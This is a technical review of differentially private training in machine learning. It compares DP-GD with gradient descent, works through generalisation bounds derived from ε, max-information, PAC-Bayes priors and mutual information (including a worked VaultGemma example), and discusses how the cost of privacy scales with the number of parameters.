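The network has two layers, with m filters for each label. A filter is a vector of weights. The network multiplies it by each patch and passes the result, the filter's response, through an activation function. This function is zero for negative responses, follows a curve of order q (at least 3) up to a small threshold κ, and is a straight line with slope 1 above κ. The prediction is the average activation for the +1 filters minus the average activation for the −1 filters.

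Gradient descent only ever adds multiples of the training patches to a filter, so each filter w can be split into

w = starting weights ± γ · μ/‖μ‖² + Σ ρ_i · ξ_i/‖ξ_i‖²,

where the sign matches the filter's label and ξ_i is the noise patch of training example i. The coefficient γ measures how much of the signal the filter has learned, and ρ_i measures how far it has memorised example i. Either can make the training loss small, but only γ helps on new data.

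### Why added noise helps the signal

The two coefficients grow at different speeds. All n examples contain the signal and add to γ, while each noise patch adds only to its own ρ_i. On the linear part of the activation, γ therefore grows about n·SNR² times as fast as ρ_i. On the curved part, a filter learns a patch faster the more strongly it already responds to it. Noise patches are longer vectors than the signal, so they start with a stronger response, and this advantage compounds. Memorisation is then faster than signal learning when n·SNR^q is below 1.

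Ordinary gradient descent starts from small weights, on the curved part. Shi and colleagues prove that if 1/SNR is at least about n^(1/q), ordinary gradient descent can make the training loss as small as desired, but the test loss is at least 0.1 at every step the theorem covers. If the starting weights are small enough, the test error is also at least 11% from a certain step onwards. The bound on the test error is more informative, because a network with a test loss of 0.1 can still classify almost everything correctly. However, that bound does not cover the earliest steps, so the theorem does not rule out that ordinary gradient descent could classify well if stopped very early.

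The noise that DP-GD adds accumulates in the filters and soon pushes the response of at least one filter for each label past κ, where the slope is 1 and the signal grows at its full rate. If 1/SNR is at most both √n/C and √d/(Cm²), where C is a large constant, the test error is at most 1% after about m/(η‖μ‖²) steps, where η is the learning rate. Training has to stop around then for both the low test error and the privacy guarantee to hold.

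DP-GD therefore has a proven advantage only when 1/SNR lies between about n^(1/q) and √n/C. With q = 3 and C = 10, this range is empty unless n exceeds a million. Outside the range, Shi and colleagues expect both methods to perform similarly, whether well or badly.

They also ran simulations with 1,000 training examples, patches of 2,000 numbers, 100 filters and a signal of length 1. The two middle columns below apply the growth factors to these settings, assuming q = 3 and leaving out constants.

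| Noise level σ_p | 1/SNR | n·SNR³ (curved part) | n·SNR² (straight part) | Test accuracy, gradient descent | Test accuracy, DP-GD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 11 | 50 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.3 | 13.4 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 95% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 22.4 | 0.09 | 2 | 75% | 95% |

Gradient descent falls behind once the factor for the curved part drops below 1, as the theory predicts. But the proofs don't cover these runs, because the theorem for DP-GD requires d to be at least m⁴n², which is 100 trillion for this network, ignoring constants.

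### How private the winning network is

When the noise patch is longer than the signal, the guarantee in the theorem works out as

ε = C₄ · m³ · log(2/δ) / (n² · SNR⁴),

where C₄ is another unspecified constant. If q = 3 and 1/SNR is near the lower end of the range, ε shrinks as the dataset grows, roughly as n^(−2/3). Near the upper end, n cancels out and more data does not improve ε at all.

Shi and colleagues give no ε for their simulations, but it can be estimated from their privacy lemma. At σ_p = 0.5, with their added noise of standard deviation 0.01 and δ = 0.00001, ε is about 10 after ten steps and 42 after a hundred. The theorem's stopping time is roughly 1,000 steps at their learning rate, by which point ε would be about 240. The simulations are good evidence that noise can help this network, but they provide little evidence about training with a meaningful level of privacy.

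The update rule also leaves out clipping. Shi and colleagues instead bound the gradient by assuming that every noise patch has roughly its typical length, and they add the small probability of a longer one to δ. The proof therefore does not cover a record whose noise patch is ten times longer than usual, although differential privacy has to protect that record too.

The noise helps by moving filters off the flat part of the activation, which has little to do with hiding individual records. An ordinary ReLU, the most common activation of this type, has slope 1 for every positive response, so it has no flat part there to escape. Larger starting weights would probably have a similar effect, but the theorem for gradient descent assumes small ones. Shi and colleagues write that their SNR conditions "are not intended to guide practice".

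### Similar models with the opposite result

*Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* also trains a two-layer network with noisy gradient descent and no clipping, but its activation is a power curve with no straight part. The private network learns the signal only if both SNR·nε and SNR^q·n are large enough. In the noisiest simulation above, SNR^q·n is 0.09, so no value of ε would meet this condition. When ordinary training memorises the noise, private training does too unless ε is very small, and the test loss then stays high however large the dataset is. The most obvious reason for the disagreement is the shape of the activation, since without a straight part the added noise can't give the signal the same boost.

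The result also depends on the noise patch carrying no useful information. In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, each class has its own pattern of noise, so memorising it helps the network recognise unusual members of the class. Clipping shrinks the updates that store these patterns, and the added noise blurs the patterns. As a result, DP-SGD has a much higher test error on the long tail than on the data as a whole. Shi and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that DP-SGD can help on long-tailed data, although it concludes the opposite. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) likewise concludes that DP-SGD harms fairness and robustness to adversarial inputs.

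Whether less memorisation helps therefore depends on the data. Real photographs contain both irrelevant details, such as uninformative backgrounds, and useful ones, such as rare markings that identify a species.

### Noise and early stopping without privacy

An engineer who doesn't need privacy can still clip gradients, add noise, stop early or use any other private training method, as well as many methods that are not private. The best private method therefore can't be more accurate than the best method overall. Private training can only beat a particular baseline, and the result depends on how good that baseline was.

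Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, show that a simple non-private change can also make gradient descent generalise on data made of signal and noise patches. At each step, their method flips the labels of a small random share of the training examples. This keeps the memorised noise from growing beyond a constant level, while the signal, which all the examples share, keeps growing. They use a squared activation and study cases where 1/SNR is at least about √n, which is noisier than the range in which Shi and colleagues prove an advantage for DP-GD. In these cases, ordinary gradient descent has a test error of at least 24%, while the error with label flipping approaches zero as the dimension grows. The training loss stays high with label flipping because the network never fits the flipped labels.

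Huang and colleagues also trained VGG-16, a standard deep image network, on part of CIFAR-10 after adding noise to the fine detail of the pictures. Label flipping gave higher test accuracy than ordinary gradient descent, and the difference grew as the noise increased. Sharpness-aware minimisation, another non-private method, also suppresses memorisation early in training, but it needs a stronger signal and about twice the computation per step.

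Larger experiments also suggest that the gains come from randomness rather than privacy. Sander, Sylvestre and Durmus (2024), in *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD*, trained networks from scratch on ImageNet for 72,000 steps. Ordinary SGD tends to find better solutions with small batches than with large ones, an effect known as implicit bias. They found that the advantage of small batches persisted when they added Gaussian noise without clipping, even when the noise was larger than the gradient. In a toy network that has to pick out a few relevant inputs, extra noise strengthened the bias towards simple solutions.

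This only partly supports the case for private training. Sander and colleagues compared noisy runs with one another, so the ImageNet result doesn't show that adding noise works better than ordinary SGD. In their analysis of overparameterised linear regression, the added noise shrinks as the training error falls, whereas the noise in DP-SGD stays the same size and would keep the model from converging. Strong privacy also requires very large batches, which lose the small-batch advantage.

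For distributed training with corrupted updates, *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* proves that adding more privacy noise narrows the generalisation gap when the noise is already heavy but widens it when the noise is light.

Early stopping has a separate role in private training, because every extra step adds privacy noise. *How Private is Your Attention?* (2025) trained a simplified attention layer, a component of language models, at ε = 0.8 for between 1 and 480 steps. The test error fell at first, then rose as the accumulated noise outweighed the benefit of further training, so stopping early limited damage caused by privacy. However, the private model was much more robust to perturbed data than ridge regression, a standard non-private method that penalises large weights.

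In large networks, early stopping may not be needed to control memorisation. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports that large convolutional and residual image networks reached their best test performance after fitting every training label, including the wrong ones. Theoretical work on shallow networks predicts instead that fitting wrong labels eventually worsens test performance. If the difference holds up, proofs about two-layer networks may overstate how much large networks gain from training that prevents memorisation.

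### Comparisons with non-private baselines

Shi and colleagues compare DP-GD only with plain gradient descent. *Privacy for Free in the Overparameterized Regime* makes the same comparison and claims only that DP-GD matches gradient descent. The linear classifiers in *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure* beat their non-private baselines on some datasets, which the paper attributes to overfitting in the baselines. This happened mainly when the number of examples was close to the number of input features, where ordinary regularisation also helps.

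Kulynych and colleagues' well-regularised non-private deep network was more accurate than DP-SGD with importance sampling on the worst-performing CelebA group. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) still describes a large accuracy gap between DP-SGD and non-private baselines, even at moderate privacy levels.

### Training on mislabelled data

Private training may predict better than ordinary training when some of the data is mislabelled, because memorising a wrong label is rarely useful. Clipping should also help. Suppose a batch has 90 correctly labelled examples whose gradients have length 0.1, and 10 mislabelled ones whose gradients have length 10 and point the opposite way. Without clipping, the mislabelled gradients add up to 100 and the correct ones to 9, so the update follows the wrong labels. Clipping at length 1 reduces the mislabelled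 total to 10, which is still more than 9, but clipping at 0.1 reduces it to 1, so the update follows the correct labels.

*Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) found this kind of benefit in non-private training. Its method estimates gradients from changes in the loss instead of computing them directly. When the researchers mislabelled up to 40% of the training data, clipping improved test accuracy, and the method clipped mislabelled examples significantly more often than correctly labelled ones. At 50% the benefit disappeared, because correctly and incorrectly labelled examples behaved alike.

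However, *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) cites a 2020 result by Menon and colleagues that gradient clipping alone does not make neural networks robust to wrong labels. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) explains this using a linear model, in which an outlier keeps affecting the weights even when its gradient is clipped. Its remedy, which DP-SGD does not use, is to clip the gradient with respect to the predicted probabilities. This makes the loss almost flat when the model gives an example's label a very low probability.

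Private methods designed to handle wrong labels tend to extend DP-SGD. *Near Optimal Private and Robust Linear Regression* (2023) achieves both privacy and robustness to corrupted labels, but relies on a clipping threshold that adapts during training. Mohapatra's *Differentially Private Learning with Noisy Labels* adds a step that removes suspicious examples, and describes learning from mislabelled private data as an unsolved problem.

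Private training can also make a model overconfident about mislabelled data. *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners* (2022) randomised the labels of 60% or 80% of the training examples in MNLI, a dataset with three possible answers. With 60% randomised, about 60% of the labels are still correct, because some random labels are right by chance, so an ideal model would be at most 60% confident. The models trained with DP-SGD were almost 100% confident. Such a model may still choose the right answer, but its confidence doesn't reflect how many of its training labels were wrong.

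## How much the guarantee is worth at the privacy levels in use

The swapping argument limits the expected generalisation gap of every private training method, but a limit of 99 percentage points is of little use. The table gives the limit at four values of ε, with δ small enough to ignore. The last column uses the argument's other inequality, which gives a tighter limit for networks that fit their training data well.

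| ε | Largest expected gap, (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) | Older limit, e^ε − 1 | Largest expected test error if expected training error is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0 points | 10.5 points | 11% |
| 1 | 46 points | 172 points | 27% |
| 2 | 76 points | 639 points | 74% |
| 8 | 99.9 points | about 298,000 points | 99.97% |

The formula of Kulynych and colleagues gives a tighter bound than the older one at every ε, but at larger values of ε it mostly replaces impossible bounds with uninformative ones. Zhang and colleagues measured a generalisation gap of 11 points for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Guaranteeing a gap that small would require an ε of about 0.22 in a private network. Ponomareva and colleagues accept ε up to 10, and the private versions of GPT-J had ε = 8 and ε = 16.

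At ε = 1 the last column is more encouraging, because a network with 10% training error can't have an expected test error above 27%. But reaching 10% training error is hard with that much noise.

All these limits use only the ε of the training procedure, and they allow for the worst possible replacement example. Two lines of work get tighter limits by using the fact that the examples are random draws and by analysing the noise itself.

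### Max-information

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* introduced approximate max-information to unify two reasons why an analysis might generalise: it is differentially private, or its result has a short description. Let S be the training set and S′ a separate dataset from the same source. The max-information of a training method A, at failure probability β, is the smallest M such that

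Pr[(A(S), S) ∈ E] ≤ e^M · Pr[(A(S′), S) ∈ E] + β

for every event E that concerns a model and a dataset together. On the right, the model comes from separate data and knows nothing about S. The inequality lets us treat a trained model as if it had never seen its training set, at a price set by M and β.

For example, let E be the event that the test error exceeds the error on S by more than τ. For a model trained on separate data, the chance of this is at most e^(−2nτ²), by a standard inequality for averages of independent outcomes. For a model trained on S it is therefore at most e^(M − 2nτ²) + β. If we accept a total failure probability η, the gap is at most

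√((M + log(1/(η − β))) / 2n).

With many training examples, the bound depends almost entirely on M/n, the max-information per example. It allows a generalisation gap of 10 percentage points when M/n is 0.02, 50 points when it is 0.5, and 100 points when it is 2, which makes the bound vacuous.

For pure privacy (δ = 0), the classic result was that M is at most nε²/2 + ε√(n log(2/β)/2). Lampert and colleagues extended it to (ε, δ)-privacy and tightened it. Write β₀ for β − nδ. Then M is at most the smaller of nε and

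nε²/8 + ε√(n log(1/β₀)/2) + (nδ/β₀) · c(ε),

where c(ε) is roughly e^(2ε) + ε when n is large.

The first term, the information term, is a quarter of its size in the older analysis. Under pure privacy, changing one training example changes the probability of producing a given model by at most a factor of e^ε. Across all possible values of that example, the logarithms of these probabilities therefore lie in an interval of width ε, where the older analysis allowed 2ε. The information term grows with the square of this width.

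The next table applies the old and new formulas to 50,000 examples under pure privacy, with 95% confidence and β = 2.5%.

| ε | M, classic result | Largest gap | M, new result | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 283 | 5.4 points | 93 | 3.1 points |
| 1 | 25,331 | 50 points | 6,554 | 26 points |
| 2 | 100,000 | vacuous | 25,607 | 51 points |
| 8 | 400,000 | vacuous | 400,000 | vacuous |

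At ε = 1, the new limit for a single training run is 26 points, lower than the 46 points that the swapping formula allows on average. Max-information accounts for which examples are likely to turn up, whereas the swapping formula covers the worst possible pair of datasets. The new bound becomes vacuous at an ε of about 4, so it still doesn't help at the values that Ponomareva and colleagues treat as reasonable.

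### What δ does to the bound

The table doesn't apply to DP-SGD, because Gaussian noise never gives pure privacy. When δ is above zero, the formula holds only if β exceeds nδ, and Lampert and colleagues proved that this restriction is unavoidable.

Their counterexample is an algorithm that usually outputs nothing. With probability nδ, it picks one training example at random and publishes it along with its position in the dataset S. Changing one record affects the output only if the algorithm publishes that record, which happens with probability δ, so the algorithm is (0, δ)-private. With probability nδ, then, the output contains an example that matches the record at the stated position in S. If the algorithm had run on separate data, they would match only by coincidence, and the probability of that can be as small as we like if there are enough possible examples. So no single finite M works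 in every case once β is below nδ.

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.00001, nδ is 0.5, so this algorithm publishes a record half the time. Any max-information bound derived from ε and δ alone must allow for this outcome, however small ε is.

This obstacle applies to max-information but not to generalisation, because publishing one record out of 50,000 hardly changes the generalisation gap. Max-information is a stricter measure because it covers every possible link between a model and its data, and the applications below need that generality.

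One remedy is to quote the guarantee at a smaller δ. With δ = 0.0000001, nδ falls to 0.005, and for β = 2.5% the correction term at ε = 1 is only about 2, compared with 6,250 for the main term. The same training run then has a larger ε. For a single release with Gaussian noise, the usual formula makes ε about a fifth larger when δ falls from 0.00001 to 0.0000001. But readers can't convert a published pair of ε and δ to a smaller δ unless they know how the noise was added.

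### The Rényi version

Rényi privacy describes Gaussian noise more fully, and Lampert and colleagues use it to avoid the restriction on β. A Rényi guarantee converts to an ordinary (ε, δ) guarantee for every δ > 0, so it rules out the algorithm that sometimes publishes a record. Some of that algorithm's outcomes are possible on one dataset and impossible on its neighbour, which makes the Rényi divergence infinite.

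Their theorem first combines the order and the privacy parameter into an effective ε,

ε̃ = ε + log(8/β)/(α − 1),

and then sets v = nε̃²/8. For any β between 0 and 1, the max-information is at most

v + 2√(v log(2/β)) + log(2/β)/(α − 1).

A simpler bound, n(ε + log(1/β)/(α − 1)), is smaller when privacy is weak. The bound rises gradually as β decreases, and there is no value of β below which it disappears.

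For example, a single release computed from 50,000 examples, with Gaussian noise ten times as large as the greatest effect of swapping one example, has an ε of about 0.34 at δ = 0.00001. The (ε, δ) theorem then gives no useful limit on the gap at 95% confidence. In the Rényi theorem, the best order is about 35. With β = 2.5%, ε̃ is 0.345, v is about 740 and the max-information is at most about 860, which limits the gap to 9.3 points.

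For DP-SGD that passes through the data once, in separate batches, Lampert and colleagues also derive a max-information bound directly from the noise. Its main term is n/σ², where σ is the noise multiplier, so the bound per example depends mostly on σ. For a fixed σ, splitting the same data into more and smaller batches lowers the bound but harms the model, because each batch adds new noise.

### Priors learned from the data

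Max-information is most useful combined with PAC-Bayes bounds, which tend to be vacuous if the prior does not depend on the data. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, proposed learning the prior privately from the same data. Because no single example can change such a prior much, it should reflect the data distribution more than the particular sample.

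The proof is short. For any fixed prior P, call a dataset bad if the PAC-Bayes bound fails on it for some posterior. Bad datasets turn up with a small probability η′. If the prior comes from the data, the dataset might be bad for its own prior, but the definition of max-information limits the chance of this to e^M · η′ + β. Choosing η′ small enough to compensate adds M to the numerator of the bound. In the notation of Lampert and colleagues, with M taken at β = η/2, the following holds with probability at least 1 − η for every posterior Q at once:

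kl(training error ‖ test error) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + M + log(4√n/η)) / n.

Here kl(a‖b) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. If the right side is 0.02, the gap is at most 10 percentage points, and this limit is smaller when the training error is close to 0% or 100%.

Setting Q equal to P gives a bound for the private model. KL(Q‖P) is then zero, and M is the only substantial penalty. Training Q further on the data without privacy usually lowers the training error but adds KL(Q‖P) to the penalty. The final model is then no longer private, although its bound still depends on a private starting point.

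Dziugaite and Roy used pure privacy and the classic formula, in which the penalty per example is ε²/2 plus a small term. They found that the best ε is often much less than 1. To reach such values, they used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds Gaussian noise to each gradient step. After enough steps, under suitable conditions, SGLD should produce nearly a random draw from a Gibbs distribution, in which a model's probability falls exponentially as its training loss rises, at a rate set by the inverse temperature τ. An exact draw is private with ε = 2τΔ/n, where Δ is the range of the loss.

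A network with 600 units in each hidden layer was trained on 50,000 MNIST images, with the loss capped at 4. With τ = 1,000 for the prior, ε is 0.16 and the privacy penalty per example is about 0.014. The posterior was then trained at higher values of τ, which fit the data more closely.

| τ for the posterior | Test error | Bound with private prior | Older bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 12% | 21% | 26% |
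| 30,000 | 7% | 35% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 6% | 65% | 100% |

The older bound, by Guy Lever, François Laviolette and John Shawe-Taylor, depends on τ but not on the data. It has to hold for random labels too, so it must become vacuous before τ is large enough for a network to fit them. The bound with a private prior keeps the KL term, which can be smaller on easy data. On a synthetic task with only 50 training examples, this bound kept tracking the error past the point where the same network began to overfit random labels.

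The weak point of the 21% figure is that it depends on an assumption about the sampler. The guarantee covers an exact draw from the Gibbs distribution, and nobody could check how close SGLD had come to one. Dziugaite and Roy proved that a prior mean close to a private one is enough, but they couldn't measure how close theirs was. They were reassured that they never saw a bound violated, but acknowledged that the bounds might be too loose to reveal an error.

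### Certified error for networks trained with DP-SGD

Lampert and colleagues removed that assumption by computing the max-information of DP-SGD as they ran it. They trained a network with 1.2 million parameters on MNIST and three networks on CIFAR-10. In the table, "certified" means an upper limit on test error with 95% confidence, computed from the training data alone. The last column gives the best certified error when the prior is random and fixed in advance.

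| Network | Private network, training error | Certified | After more training without privacy, training error | Certified | Certified with a fixed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.2 million parameters, one pass | 23.8% | 33.7% | 16.3% | 27.3% | 32.5% |
| MNIST, 1.2 million, random batches | 16.4% | 24.8% | 14.4% | 23.3% | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 9,946 parameters | 70.5% | 78.0% | 53.4% | 71.6% | 73.8% |
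| CIFAR-10, 5.9 million | 74.8% | 79.7% | 62.9% | 78.2% | vacuous |
| CIFAR-10, 13.2 million | 78.2% | 84.8% | 64.8% | 75.7% | vacuous |

The benefit of the privacy argument is clearest for the largest network, for which the bound with a fixed prior is vacuous. Its max-information was 757, the same as for the network with 9,946 parameters, because the formula doesn't include the number of parameters. With 50,000 images, that is 0.015 per example, which allows a generalisation gap of just under 7 points.

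The certificate is weak. Guessing gives 90% error on CIFAR-10, and the private network is certified to be only about 5 percentage points better. Further training without privacy raises this margin to about 14 points.

Lampert and colleagues don't report an ε for these runs, but we can work one out from their other figures. The MNIST network that saw the data once had a max-information of 1,381, which matches their theorem's value for twelve batches of 5,000 and a noise multiplier of 10. Those settings give an ε of about 0.7 at δ = 0.00001 for swapping one example. For the networks trained on random batches, working backwards from the Rényi theorem gives an ε of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 at a δ of about 0.00006. These guarantees are more than ten times as strict as ε = 8.

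That strictness explains why the networks fit so badly. The noise multiplier was between 10 and 100, and training lasted at most 20 passes in batches of about 5,000, which on CIFAR-10 means no more than 200 updates. The case that Abadi and colleagues worked out had a multiplier of 4 and 10,000 steps. More updates or less noise would lower the training error, but would also raise the max-information and with it the allowance for the gap. The researchers tried up to 100 combinations of clipping length, learning rate and number of passes and kept the one with the best certificate. To account for that choice, they made each certificate hold with a higher probability. This loosens the certificates only a little, because the adjustment grows with the logarithm of the number of combinations.

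The new certificate improves on Dziugaite and Roy's 2018 work more in validity and scale than in tightness. Its bound on MNIST is 23.3%, compared with their 21%, but it has no unproved step. It also extends to networks with 13 million parameters, without compressing them.

Anyone who only wants to know the test error can get a much tighter bound by holding out some data. With 10,000 held-out images, the true error is at most 1.2 points above the measured error with 95% confidence. Compression also gives stronger certificates, such as the 16.6% error bound that Lotfi and colleagues obtained on CIFAR-10. Lampert and colleagues aim to certify the whole learning process, including the stage that produces the prior, and they warn against reading their bounds as advice for practitioners.

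### A calculation from the noise settings

The certificates above hold for a single run with 95% confidence. For the average gap there is a simpler calculation that starts from the settings of DP-SGD and skips ε altogether. It uses a theorem of Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky from 2017, which Liu, Shiu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Error of Differentially Private Algorithms via Typicality*, take as their starting point. For a score between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most

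√(I / 2n),

where I is the mutual information between the training set and the finished model. It measures how much, on average, the model reveals about the data. Max-information also covers unlucky runs, up to the failure probability β, which is why it can give guarantees for a single run.

The mutual information of DP-SGD can be bounded in four steps.

1. If the training examples are independent, I is at most nK, where K is the most that the model reveals about one example to someone who already knows all the others. The n cancels, and the expected gap is at most √(K/2).
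2. The information about one example is at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real training run and any reference run that doesn't use the example. A convenient reference is the same run with that example left out.
3. This divergence adds up over the training steps. At each step the example is in the batch with probability q, and if it is, it shifts the noisy sum by at most one clipping length.
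4. Let r be the factor by which such a shift makes a given noisy sum likelier. Since the example is usually absent, the overall factor is 1 + q(r − 1). The divergence for one step is at most the average of (q(r − 1))². The average of r is 1 and the average of r² is at most e^(1/σ²), so this comes to q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1).

Over T steps,

K ≤ T · q² · (e^(1/σ²) − 1).

VaultGemma is a good test because its training settings are published. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, report 100,000 steps, an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614. The 13 trillion training tokens, cut into sequences of 1,024, make about 12.7 billion sequences. The table compares this run with the case that Abadi and colleagues worked out and with an illustrative CIFAR-10 run, whose settings are chosen so that Rényi accounting gives an ε just under 8. The values of K and the gaps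 are calculated from these settings, not measured.

| | VaultGemma | Abadi and colleagues' case | Illustrative CIFAR-10 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, T | 100,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Sampling rate, q | 0.0041% | 1% | 8.2% (4,096 of 50,000) |
| Noise multiplier, σ | 0.614 | 4 | 3 |
| Average uses of each example | 4 | 100 | 205 |
| Published or computed ε | 2.0 | 1.26 | about 7.8 |
| K | 0.0022 | 0.064 | 1.97 |
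| Largest expected gap, from K | 3.3 points | 18 points | 99 points |
| Largest expected gap, from ε | 96 points | 85 points | almost 100 points |

The values in the last row are higher than expected from the first table in this section because the ε values here are for leaving one example out, and they double when converted to replacing one example with another.

VaultGemma's noise settings guarantee an average gap of at most about 3 points on any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of next tokens the model predicts wrongly. Its ε alone guarantees almost nothing. For the CIFAR-10 run, neither the noise settings nor ε gives a useful guarantee. The estimate of K in step 4 is somewhat high, and a more careful one would roughly halve it. That would lower the limits to about 2.3 points for VaultGemma and 70 points for the CIFAR-10 run, which is still far above the gap of an ordinary CIFAR-10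 network.

Ranking by ε also puts the guarantees in the wrong order. VaultGemma has a larger ε than the case from Abadi and colleagues, but the guaranteed limit on its generalisation gap is less than a fifth as large.

### Why ε hides the difference

VaultGemma was trained on each sequence about four times in 100,000 steps. Each time, the sequence shifts the noisy sum of gradients in the direction of its own gradient by at most 1.6 standard deviations of the noise. Noise alone produces a shift that large in about 5,000 of the steps, so four more are almost impossible to notice. In the CIFAR-10 run, each picture is used about 205 times in 2,500 steps and shifts the sum by up to a third of a standard deviation each time. These shifts can add up to 68 times the standard deviation of one step's noise, while the noise summed over the whole run has a standard deviation of 50 in the same units.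 An observer who knows what to look for therefore has a fair chance of telling whether the picture was used.

VaultGemma's ε = 2 comes with a δ of about one in ten billion, so it has to cover almost every unlucky outcome, including those in which the noise fails to hide a sequence. A privacy guarantee should cover such cases, because a good average doesn't help the person whose record leaks. But the generalisation gap is an average, and events with a probability of one in a billion have practically no effect on it.

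Each training run satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs, but publications usually report only one. A divergence of 0.0022 means that leaving out one sequence changes the probability of any outcome by at most 3.3 percentage points, so VaultGemma is also private with ε = 0 and δ = 0.033. This pair would be an alarmingly weak privacy guarantee, because it would permit an algorithm to publish each record outright with a probability of 3.3%, but it is far more useful for generalisation than the published pair.

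The 3.3-point limit on the gap assumes independent examples. Sinha and colleagues state that a document can appear up to seven times in the training mixture, that a long document can be spread over several sequences, and that the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate. For a text that appears seven times, K is about 49 times as large and the limit rises to roughly 23 points, though most documents appeared fewer than three times.

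The bound also concerns the average over many training runs. Liu and colleagues point out that mutual information generally gives weak guarantees for a single run, because the limit it puts on the chance of a large generalisation gap shrinks only in inverse proportion to the size of the dataset. Other measures, such as the maximal leakage they study, give a limit that shrinks exponentially.

Liu and colleagues also improve a way of bounding mutual information that uses the number of possible datasets instead of the noise settings. It works well when each record can take only a few values. For 1,000 yes-or-no records, the earlier result they start from limits the average gap to 5.9 points without any privacy, and an ε of 0.1 lowers this only to 5.3. For 10 million records that can each take a million values, the limits are 90 and 86 points. Their own bounds are tighter, but for the large dataset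 they help substantially only when ε is small. A colour photograph can take too many values for this method to be useful, so the noise settings are a better starting point for image networks.

A larger dataset strengthens the guarantee by reducing K, which equals the number of passes over the data (Tq) times the sampling rate q times a factor that depends only on the noise. If the illustrative CIFAR-10 run had 5 million pictures instead of 50,000, with the same batch size, noise and number of passes, q and K would both fall by a factor of 100. The limit on the gap would drop from 99 points to about 10, but training would take 250,000 steps instead of 2,500.

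## Whether extra parameters make private learning harder

The bounds on the generalisation gap do not depend on the number of parameters, but noise could still harm larger networks more, raising their training and test error together. Standard theory suggests that it does, but the best experiments on image networks suggest that it mostly does not.

### Why the noise grows with the network

The noise in DP-SGD has a standard deviation of σC on every coordinate, so over p coordinates its length is about σC√p. But clipping limits each example's gradient to length C, however many parameters the network has. With C = 1 and a batch of 4,096 examples, the sum of the clipped gradients is at most 4,096 long.

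This gives a bound on error when the loss is convex, no example's gradient is longer than L, and the weights must stay inside a region of diameter β. For private gradient descent on n examples, the bound is as follows, leaving out constants and a factor that depends on δ.

1. To keep T steps private, the noise on each coordinate of the average gradient needs a standard deviation of about L√T/(nε).
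2. The noisy gradient then has an average squared length of at most G² = L² + pL²T/(n²ε²).
3. With the best step size, gradient descent gets within βG/√T of the lowest possible training loss. Substituting G gives βL√(1/T + p/(n²ε²)).

With enough steps, the 1/T term becomes negligible and the excess training loss is βL√p/(nε). More steps do not help, because each one requires adding more noise to all the others.

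*Privacy for Free in the Overparameterized Regime* traces this bound to work by Raef Bassily, Adam Smith and Abhradeep Thakurta in 2014. For new data, their bound was of order p^(1/4)/√(nε). In 2019 Bassily, Thakurta and two others improved it to

excess population risk ≤ βL · (1/√n + √p/(nε)),

up to constants and logarithms. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning from a limited sample, and the second is the cost of privacy. The table sets β and L to 1, with 50,000 examples and ε = 1, so the first term is 0.0045.

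| Parameters, p | Length of the noise in one step (σ = 3, C = 1) | Cost of privacy, √p/(nε) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | 0.002 |
| 1 million | 3,000 | 0.02 |
| 100 million | 30,000 | 0.2 |
| 2.5 billion | 150,000 | 1 |

The 2014 work also proved that no private method can avoid the factor of √p on every problem of this kind. In a typical hard case, each example is a vector with p entries of ±1/√p, and the learner has to find the direction of the average vector. Hiding one example takes noise of about 1/(nε) on each coordinate, so the noise vector has length about √p/(nε). If the average vector is that short or shorter, the learner cannot find its direction, and its excess loss is about √p/(nε). The problem is hard because every coordinate holds separate information and the learner needs all of it.

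Once p exceeds n, the error due to privacy is more than 1/(ε√n), which is larger than the error due to sampling at any ε up to 1. The table understates this because it sets βL to 1, and βL can be far larger in overparameterised models. For random-features models, Bombari and Mondelli calculate that it grows in proportion to n, which turns the 2019 bound into √n + √p/ε. With 50,000 examples and ε = 1, that is about 450 when p equals n and 1,200 when p is a million. A model that always outputs zero has a loss of about 1, so the bound is vacuous.

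### Noise in directions that the data do not use

The lower bound applies to the worst case, and many problems are easier. In a generalised linear model, such as logistic regression, a prediction depends on the weights only through a weighted sum of the input features, so noise at right angles to every possible input changes the weights but none of the predictions.

In 2021 Shuang Song and colleagues used this fact to replace p in the bound with the number of directions that the features span, or with n if that is smaller. For example, if the feature vectors have a million entries but all lie in a 100-dimensional subspace, the error added by privacy in the table falls from 0.02 to 0.0002. This result requires the weights to be free to take any value. If they have to stay inside a ball, noise in the unused directions can push them out of it, and pulling them back also shrinks their components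 in the useful directions.

*Differentially Private Non-convex Learning* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends dimension-free bounds to some models whose loss is not convex. These models pass a weighted sum of the inputs through a bounded activation, and the paper assumes that the labels follow such a model apart from random errors that average zero. Privacy then adds at most about 1/(nε)^(2/3) to the loss, or 0.0007 in the table's setting.

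Xuechen Li and colleagues showed in 2022 that extra parameters need not make private learning harder if a neural network's gradients are mostly concentrated in a few directions. Noise in the other directions then has little effect on the loss. Experiments in which larger pre-trained language models did better at private fine-tuning prompted this line of theory. For generalised linear models, it gives the same bounds as the work of Song and colleagues.

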